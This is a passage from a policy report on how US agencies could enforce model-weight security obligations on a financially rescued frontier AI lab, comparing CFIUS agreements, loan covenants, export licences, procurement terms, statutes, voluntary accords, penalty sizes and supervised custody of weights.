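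Under the draft terms, the lab sends a notice naming the model, the data centre, the fund's owners and the people who would run the servers. Because the fund would own and operate the data centre, officials should treat the deal as a transfer of the weights, whatever the contract calls it. In this example the fund comes from neither an allied nor an adversary country, so the table bars the transfer. The lab can still propose hosting a copy itself.

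Officials should ask why the fund wants a local copy. Speed is a weak reason, because sending a question from the Gulf to Europe adds perhaps a tenth of a second to an answer that takes several seconds. A law requiring government data to stay in the country is a better reason. The strongest reason is that Washington might switch the service off, as it did to every foreign user of Fable 5 in June 2026. That fear is reasonable, but it conflicts with the American government's need to keep control of the model, which it would lose over a copy it cannot switch off.

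The two sides could agree on a locked section of the data centre that only the lab's vetted staff may enter. The lab would hold the encryption keys abroad, logs would go directly to the outside monitor, and the fund could resell access only to named ministries. The American government could promise 90 days' notice before any cut-off, except in an emergency. Commerce would also have to sign that promise, because otherwise it could override the promise with another letter.

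The host government could still seize the building, whatever the contract said. The agencies should therefore approve only a model they could tolerate losing, such as one likely to have a freely downloadable equal within a year. The lab's newest model would stay in the United States, and the fund would probably pay less.

The closest real deal involved a much stronger company. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, under security assurances given to the American and Emirati governments. According to press reports, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and to check who its customers were. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft could pursue penalties against G42 through arbitration in London. He also acknowledged that weights could not then be encrypted while in use, and said Microsoft was considering a "vault within a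 vault", a physically separate area with restricted entry.

The G42 terms include many of the same requirements as the hypothetical ones, such as customer checks and a protected room. But Microsoft could do without its partner, so its threat to enforce the contract was credible. A rescued lab might depend on the Gulf fund for much of its income and would hesitate to take it to arbitration. The American government should therefore have its own right to enforce the security terms, and the fund should agree to that when it signs.

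### What the limits would cost

Refusing the Gulf deal in its original form would cost the lab up to $900 million over three years, and more if the fund withdrew. If the lab then ran short of money again, taxpayers might cover the shortfall. The agencies should record the estimated value of every deal they block, so that Congress can count security restrictions as part of the cost of the rescue. The lab would have a reason to inflate those estimates, so the agencies should count only written offers.

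Foreign customers may also leave. At the Group of Seven summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, that would hurt American AI companies and the economies that rely on them. Froman expects some countries to choose their own models even if those models are worse. According to a report covered by MeriTalk, Anthropic's withdrawal renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American AI.

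Those efforts may have little success. According to the National Law Review analysis, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and many national projects start from American or Chinese models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. A customer who gives up an American model may therefore end up with a Chinese one, which would be worse for Washington than most of the sales it might block.

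A clear agreement should worry allies less than a private letter does, provided that the government publishes the buyer categories and notice periods so that companies can plan around them. Published terms would also reduce the favouritism that OpenAI's Sam Altman objected to in June, when his company limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. He said he did not like the idea of the government picking the customers, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

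Chinese open-weight models weaken the case for strict limits because a foreign buyer can download one instead. Commerce's testing centre judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, and in July it rated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about equal to an American model released six months earlier. The gap was smaller in hacking. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited an American lab's finding that Z.ai's latest model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months before.

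If those estimates are right, blocking a sale preserves an advantage for perhaps six to eight months. That delay can be valuable for a model that finds unknown software flaws, because defenders can use the time to repair them, but it matters little for an older model. For that reason, the January 2025 rule left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, and a rescued lab's duties could similarly lapse model by model. Investors quoted in International Business Times UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* warned that the June freeze gave Chinese rivals time to catch up. Those investors had money at stake, and the freeze may have been too short to change the technical gap much, but the loss of customers was real.

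Some of that catching up may come from copying American models. The two House committees say that major Chinese developers used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American systems and copy their abilities. The committees cite federal investigations, but they wanted to make a case against Chinese models, and it is hard to tell how much of a model's skill came from copying. Even so, a limit on sales to foreign buyers doesn't stop a buyer who pretends to be American.

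The agreement should therefore cover how customers behave as well as where they come from. Copying a model this way takes a huge number of questions, so the lab could verify the identity of any customer above a set volume, look for accounts that act together, and report suspected copying to the government within a few days. An auditor could test this by opening 50 accounts under different names, using them as one buyer would, and timing how long the lab took to connect them. A lab short of money might not look very hard, because closing such accounts would reduce its revenue.

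## What could make the terms binding when there is no foreign buyer

A lab that earns money from suspicious accounts will close them only if it expects to lose more by keeping them open. CFIUS can threaten that loss because the President can block a company's deal and the committee can fine the company afterwards. Both powers depend on a covered transaction, and a purely domestic rescue does not involve one.

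A lab with no foreign buyer cannot bring itself under CFIUS's jurisdiction by asking for a review, because Congress defines that jurisdiction. The lab and Treasury could sign a contract that copied every term of a mitigation agreement, but it would be an ordinary contract. Section 721 would give the President no power to force a sale, the regulation on CFIUS penalties would not apply, and nobody would have to make the three findings unless the contract required them. To make the terms as binding as a mitigation agreement, officials would need other means of enforcement.

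| Source of force | Who signs | Who enforces | Who can waive it | What law limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign investor joins the rescue | Lab, investor and CFIUS agencies | Monitoring agencies, and the Justice Department in court | CFIUS | Terms may address only risks from the investment |
| Covenant in a federal loan or share purchase | Lab and funding agency | Funding agency, and the Justice Department in court | Funding agency | The statute behind the money, and bankruptcy law |
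| Export licence condition | Commerce issues it, and the lab accepts it by using the licence | Commerce and the Justice Department | Commerce | It reaches only exports |
| Procurement condition | Lab and buying agency | Buying agency and the Justice Department | Buying agency, within procurement rules | It must relate to the purchase |
| New statute | Congress and the President, but not the lab | The agency that the statute names | Congress, though a president may decline to enforce | The Constitution |

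### Inviting a foreign investor

Suppose a Japanese pension fund invests $500 million in the lab alongside a $6 billion federal loan and gets a board seat. CFIUS could probably review the investment and ask for a mitigation agreement, but probably not if the fund took a small passive stake instead.

The agreement could cover only risks that the fund brought, so it could keep the fund's staff away from the weights but probably could not require defences against another country's hackers. It might also end once the fund sold its shares, even though thieves would want the weights as much as before.

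### Covenants in the federal money

A covenant is a promise that a borrower or company makes in a financing contract. Bank loans commonly require regular reports and bar the borrower from selling major assets without the lender's consent, so a ban on selling model weights would be a familiar kind of term. Investors can negotiate similar covenants when they buy shares.

The government often hasn't asked for binding terms. According to Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps* (2026), three departments and the Development Finance Corporation, a federal investment agency, have committed $30.8 billion to 49 equity and similar deals since January 2025. The Intel stake came without a board seat or rights to information, and the government agreed to vote with the board. The article, an opinion piece, contrasts this with private-equity firms and restructuring lenders, which would typically insist on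 covenants and a right to consent to major decisions.

The funding agency also needs legal authority to provide the money and to impose its conditions. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, for example, cannot finance technology with exclusively defence uses, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Considers $15B Loan to Young AI Factory Firm*. That rule would not exclude a general-purpose AI model, though the office might refuse for other reasons. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been barred from using its emergency powers to rescue a single failing company.

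The 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG shows the legal risk of imposing terms without clear authority. The Federal Reserve lent AIG money and took almost 80 percent of the company. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the shares. He awarded no damages, because without the loan the shareholders would probably have lost everything. An appeals court dismissed the claim in 2017, ruling that the shareholder had no right to bring it. The government therefore kept its money, but a lab's investors might find a better way to sue. Congress could remove much of this risk by authorising the security terms together with the funds.

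Bankruptcy is a bigger threat to covenants, since a rescued lab might still fail. A company in bankruptcy can ask the court to let it reject a burdensome contract, which could leave the government with only a claim for money. A filing also halts most attempts to collect debts or seize collateral. The law exempts agencies enforcing regulatory powers, but not an agency protecting its own loan.

A lien on the lab's model weights would help make the terms binding by giving the government a legal claim on the weights if the lab defaulted on its debt to the government. If the bankruptcy court ordered the weights sold, the government could normally bid that debt instead of cash. The government would need to obtain the lien before other lenders did and register it properly.

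Covenants also usually end when the borrower repays. A lab that recovered could refinance with a private bank and then be free to sell its weights. The security terms should therefore go in a separate agreement that outlasts the loan.

### Export licences and federal contracts

Commerce can attach conditions to an export licence and impose severe penalties, including fines and prosecution, on companies that break them. A licence to host a model in Singapore could require the lab to hold the encryption keys and report who enters the building. Commerce would need no new statute to set such conditions.

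But a condition on an export binds only a company that exports. It could not require the lab to remove weights from a laptop in San Francisco, unless the laptop belonged to a foreign employee. Extending the rules to those employees harms the lab, as Anthropic learned from Commerce's June 2026 order. Lawfare puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs at up to 70 percent, so a ban on foreign nationals could keep a lab from using its own models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that both of Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18 days. The government would find it hard to threaten this much damage to a company it is paying to keep alive.

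If the government rescued a lab by buying its services in advance, procurement conditions would be a suitable way to bind it. The Pentagon might pay $3 billion for several years of access to a lab's models and require the lab to protect them. The contract would give the agency ordinary remedies, such as withholding payment or ending the purchase. But the condition would have to relate to what the agency was buying. Officials could easily justify protecting a model that the military uses, but might struggle to justify limits on a different model that the lab wanted to license abroad. The agency would also have to follow the rules on competition or justify an exception.

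The strongest enforcement tool is the False Claims Act, which applies to federal loans as well as purchases. A company that knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees who know about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. If the lab had to certify before every payment that it was complying with the terms, a false certificate could make it liable for these damages and penalties, and hundreds of employees would have a financial reason to expose it.

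Under the False Claims Act, a lie has to be important enough to affect the government's payment. If officials knew of a violation and paid anyway, the Supreme Court treats that as strong evidence against a claim, so every breach that officials overlooked would make a later lawsuit harder. A federal judge in Florida also ruled in 2024 that the Act's whistleblower lawsuits are unconstitutional, and the government appealed, so an agreement should use the Act without depending on whistleblowers to bring the lawsuits.

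### A new statute

A statute could bind every lab above some size, with or without a rescue. It would still apply after a lab repaid its loan, and an agency could generally keep enforcing it during a bankruptcy. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility. A statute would be the most direct way for Congress to do so.

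The closest bills cover other dangers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. A failing lab could drop below the revenue threshold just as its weights became most vulnerable. The bill would also exclude unreleased models, which a thief might want most.

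Votes are another obstacle. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, the override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

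Weight security may be among the easier AI measures to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks some bipartisan measures might get 70 or more Senate votes, and uses the theft of weights as his main example. He wants strict AI legislation, so his count may be optimistic, though he expects a strong standalone bill to be hard to pass. Lawmakers could also attach the terms to a must-pass bill.

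A rescue might make binding conditions easier to pass, because a President who needed Congress to appropriate the money would have a reason to accept conditions he would veto in a separate bill. Congress could also enact the conditions before any lab was failing, so that no agency could lend to a frontier lab without them.

### Promises without enforcement

The administration has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* reports that the document contains no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not specify what the auditors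 must test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the signatories allowed for the steps to become law later.

Two days after the signing, the Council on Foreign Relations published *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in which Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS, compared the accord with the agreements his team used to negotiate. He quoted the accord's phrase "we believe each company should implement" and wrote that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove such a statement false. If a company believes it should hire an auditor and never hires one, it has not broken a promise. Martin prefers "will" or "shall", and the only "will" he found was in a promise that the companies would meet regularly.

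The accord's last sentence is somewhat firmer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it as "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But it sets no deadline, and the companies decide what satisfies the commitment. Wheeler (2026) also objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define their own oversight. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that the policy expert Luiza Jarovsky objected to undefined terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls".

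A binding version of the auditor promise might read, in wording invented for this report: "By 31 March, the lab shall give an auditor approved by the monitoring agencies every log of access to the weights. The auditor shall report to those agencies within ten days." An official could tell on 1 April whether the lab had complied.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, suggesting that public promises could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punish labs that break them, since it acts against companies that deceive the public. That might work if a lab falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, but it would be much harder to show that a lab had lied about what it believed it should do. The FTC also generally has to win an order against a company before it can fine that company for deception, so the first broken promise might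 cost little. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump ally who has advised him on AI, argued that existing laws already punish neglect, while critics replied that they do so only after the damage. Punishing a lab after its model weights were stolen would not undo the theft.

The government's testing framework, which grew out of an executive order of 2 June 2026, is also voluntary. The order asked developers to let officials test certain models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren expects labs to take part, if only to head off stricter rules. Under section 3(c), quoted in Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing,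 preclearance, or permitting". The clause does not stop an agency from using powers it has under other laws, so a lender could still make testing a condition of its loan.

The administration showed the framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together parts of it from people familiar with the meeting and other reports. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a source told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies would hold the submitted models in high-security environments, log all access in detail and limit their own employees' use during the review. These requirements resemble the access terms in a mitigation agreement, but a lab can decline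 them.

Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the federal testing framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and asked whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. A rescue agreement that required the lab to "follow the federal testing framework" would have the same uncertainties. Officials could change the rules without telling the lab's other lenders, who might not know that a payment was at risk. The agreement should instead attach a fixed version of the framework and require both sides to sign any changes.

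### How large a penalty has to be

Martin argues that companies will spend enough on safety only if violations cost them more than racing ahead earns. He notes that Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, while its revenue grew more than tenfold to $4.6 billion. Such a company has strong reasons to spend any additional money on a better model.

A lab can expect to profit from a single breach when its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance that the government detects the breach. Suppose a foreign buyer offers $2 billion for weights that the lab has promised not to sell, and officials have a 25 percent chance of finding out. The penalty must exceed $8 billion to deter the sale, because a quarter of $8 billion is $2 billion. At the same chance of detection, T-Mobile's record $60 million fine would deter only gains below $15 million.

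| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $2 billion gain | Largest gain that a $60 million fine deters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | $20 billion | $6 million |
| 25 percent | $8 billion | $15 million |
| 50 percent | $4 billion | $30 million |
| 90 percent | $2.2 billion | $54 million |

A fine the size of T-Mobile's, $60 million, could discourage a lab from cutting corners on security. If a lab leaves thirty security posts unfilled at $300,000 each, it saves $9 million a year, but a 25 percent chance of that fine has an expected cost of $15 million. The same fine would do almost nothing to deter the sale of a frontier model.

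Existing maximum fines are higher than that record fine but still fall short. The export control statute allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, but only if the sale needed a licence. The maximum here would be $4 billion, which would be enough only if the chance of detection were at least 50%. Under H.R. 9917, a company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day, so its fines would take at least 400 days to reach $8 billion. At the bill's ordinary maximum of $2 million a day, they would take about eleven years.

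Taking back the proceeds reduces the additional fine needed to deter a sale. If the lab always loses the $2 billion when caught, a further $6 billion fine deters it as much as an $8 billion fine alone. But the government can collect only what the lab has. Suppose the lab has $1 billion in other assets and still holds the $2 billion from the sale, so the government could take at most $3 billion. The sale would then be profitable on average unless the chance of detection were above two-thirds, however large a fine the agreement allowed.

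Better detection therefore deters a poor company more than a higher maximum penalty does. A $2 billion payment is hard to hide from an auditor who can read the lab's bank statements, and the buyer will probably use the model in ways that customers notice. Detection may be much less likely if the buyer disguises the payment as an ordinary services contract.

The calculation assumes that managers know the odds and compare them with the gain. Marlink's violations looked more like carelessness, and a lab that forgets about a backup copy makes no such comparison. Managers may also discount a fine that arrives years later, when they expect to have left the company.

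### Why fines suit a rescued lab badly

Suppose the government lends a lab $6 billion and later fines it $500 million for a breach. The lab pays the fine out of the loan. If it then cannot meet its payroll, officials have to either lend it another $500 million, which cancels the punishment, or refuse and risk destroying the company they are trying to save.

A fine still costs something if the lab has other income or private shareholders expect their shares to recover. But if the government owns a fifth of the lab, taxpayers bear a fifth of that loss. Other remedies avoid some of these problems.

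If the government pays for a rescue in stages, it can withhold later payments when the lab breaks the terms, without having to recover money the lab has already spent. It did something similar with General Motors and Chrysler. In December 2008 it gave them emergency loans on condition that they produce credible plans to become viable. In March 2009 it rejected both plans and provided only enough working capital for 60 days at General Motors and 30 days at Chrysler while they tried again. Both companies later went through bankruptcy with government support, so the deadlines had consequences.

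The deterrent shrinks as the government pays out the money, though. If a lab expects $6 billion in twelve equal payments, a 25 percent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $1.5 billion on the day it signs, already less than the $2 billion it would gain from the sale. After eight payments, only $2 billion remains, so the expected loss would match the gain only if officials were certain to catch the breach. The government could hold back a large final payment. It should also separate money for wages from money for expansion, since threatening to stop the wages of people guarding the weights would be self-defeating.

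A default lets the lender demand repayment of the whole loan at once. For a lab that has already spent the money, this probably means bankruptcy, and other lenders' contracts may let them demand repayment too. Officials will therefore hesitate to declare a default, and managers will notice. A default clause could give the government a more useful remedy, such as the right to appoint directors or put a custodian in charge of the weights. That right should take effect on a security breach rather than a bankruptcy filing, because bankruptcy courts often refuse to enforce clauses triggered by a filing.

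Clawbacks penalize the people who make the decisions. Banks that took rescue money after 2008 had to recover some executive bonuses if they were based on materially inaccurate figures. For a lab, holding part of each executive's shares in escrow with a third party would be easier than recovering money the executive has already spent. If a manager stood to gain $10 million from a forbidden sale and expected a 25 percent chance of detection, the escrow would need to hold more than $40 million to deter the sale. Few managers at a failing company would have shares worth that much. Escrow also gives executives a reason to hide a breach they discover, so the agreement should protect the shares of anyone who reports one promptly.

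The threat of prison can deter managers who have little money. Wilful export violations carry up to 20 years, and lying to a federal agency is already a crime. The agreement could require the chief executive to certify every quarter that the lab has sold no covered weights without consent. This works well for sales, which the chief executive would normally know about, but badly for theft, because an honest executive cannot swear that nobody has secretly copied a file. The best security staff might also refuse a job that carried a risk of prosecution for theft they had missed. Prosecutors would have to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the President could pardon anyone they convicted.

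Supervised custody relies least on threats. The lab would split the key that decrypts its most valuable weights with an outside custodian, so that neither could copy them alone. A sale without consent would then be difficult even for managers willing to go to prison. The custodian should refuse any transfer that lacks written government consent, but the government should not hold a key of its own. Otherwise it could work with the custodian to take the weights without the lab.

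Custody would slow the lab's engineers and make the custodian a target for spies. Custody suits unreleased models much better than models that run on thousands of machines for customers, and it does nothing to limit leases of computing power. Staged payments may be enough for leases, because the sums are smaller and an auditor can compare customers' bills with chip use.

A sensible combination would use custody for the most valuable weights, staged payments for most other duties and personal certificates for foreign sales. Fines would remain for minor breaches, and default would be a last resort.

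### Objections to giving the government this much power

A lender wants its money back, so it may be a poor judge of security breaches. If a lucrative foreign contract is the lab's easiest way to repay, the funding agency has a reason to allow it. Declaring a default would also mean admitting that the agency's loan had gone bad. The Pentagon's possible loan to Hadrian raises a related problem, because former defence officials told ProPublica that the government might pay the company for products and receive the same money back as loan repayments.

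The agreement could have one department lend and another judge compliance, with any waiver requiring both departments' signatures and a notice to Congress. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because both departments would still answer to the same president. The notice to Congress is probably the more valuable protection, since the committees that receive it do not report to him.

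A dependent lab would also be vulnerable to political pressure. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Ferren. In November, Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board before it reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive amid a counter-intelligence scandal. Horowitz cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. Neither company depended on a federal rescue. A lab waiting for its next payment would be much easier to pressure, and officials could describe almost any demand as a security concern.

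Even without an agreement, an official could delay the lab's money. A closed list of obligations might help. An independent bank could hold the federal funds and release each payment automatically unless the security agency certified in writing that the lab had broken a term on the list. Officials would then be unable to delay payments to press other demands. They could still make those demands in a private telephone call, and a frightened chief executive might comply.

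A lab with enough influence over the White House might also have its obligations waived. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reads the softening of the June order as confirming a view that technology executives have great influence there. Rasser, writing in War on the Rocks, proposes a permanent agency, created by statute, to review AI security. He accepts that industry could capture it or politicians could misuse it, but replies that officials already act on companies' unverified claims, and that Congress can design an agency with better protection than the present system has. That is a fair answer if Congress funds the agency properly, but experience with CFIUS monitoring suggests that adequate staffing is harder to achieve than good design.

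Secrecy makes all of these problems worse. CFIUS keeps most of its agreements confidential, partly to protect companies' commercial information, and the administration has kept its testing framework from the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group quoted by Nolan, said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Secrecy is harder to justify in a rescue than in a private deal because taxpayers are paying for the rescue. The government could publish the agreement and every waiver, and keep only the details of the lab's defences in a classified annex. Other labs would then know what terms they would have to accept if they asked for money.

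Favouritism could affect who gets a rescue as well as how officials enforce the terms. Hadrian's reported $15 billion loan would be almost twice the company's value, and one of Hadrian's investors is a firm where the President's son is a partner. The Pentagon disputes the figure and denies that political connections influence its decisions. Standard terms that Congress wrote in advance would make special treatment easier to see, particularly if the law barred anyone with a financial interest in a lab from negotiating with it. Congress would also have to decide how to handle the effects on competition, because a rescued lab with expensive security duties would be at a disadvantage, while one that advertised its government backing might win customers from safer rivals.

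Some critics would refuse the rescue altogether. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare to resist bailout requests from big technology companies if the AI boom collapses. Refusal would avoid most of the conflicts above and make the owners bear their losses, but it would leave the weights with a company that could no longer pay its guards, and then with a bankruptcy trustee who must raise money for creditors. The government could instead let the company fail and pay only for custody of the weights until the court approved a buyer. That would cost far less than keeping the whole lab open, but officials would need the legal authority and a custodian ready before the lab ran out of cash.
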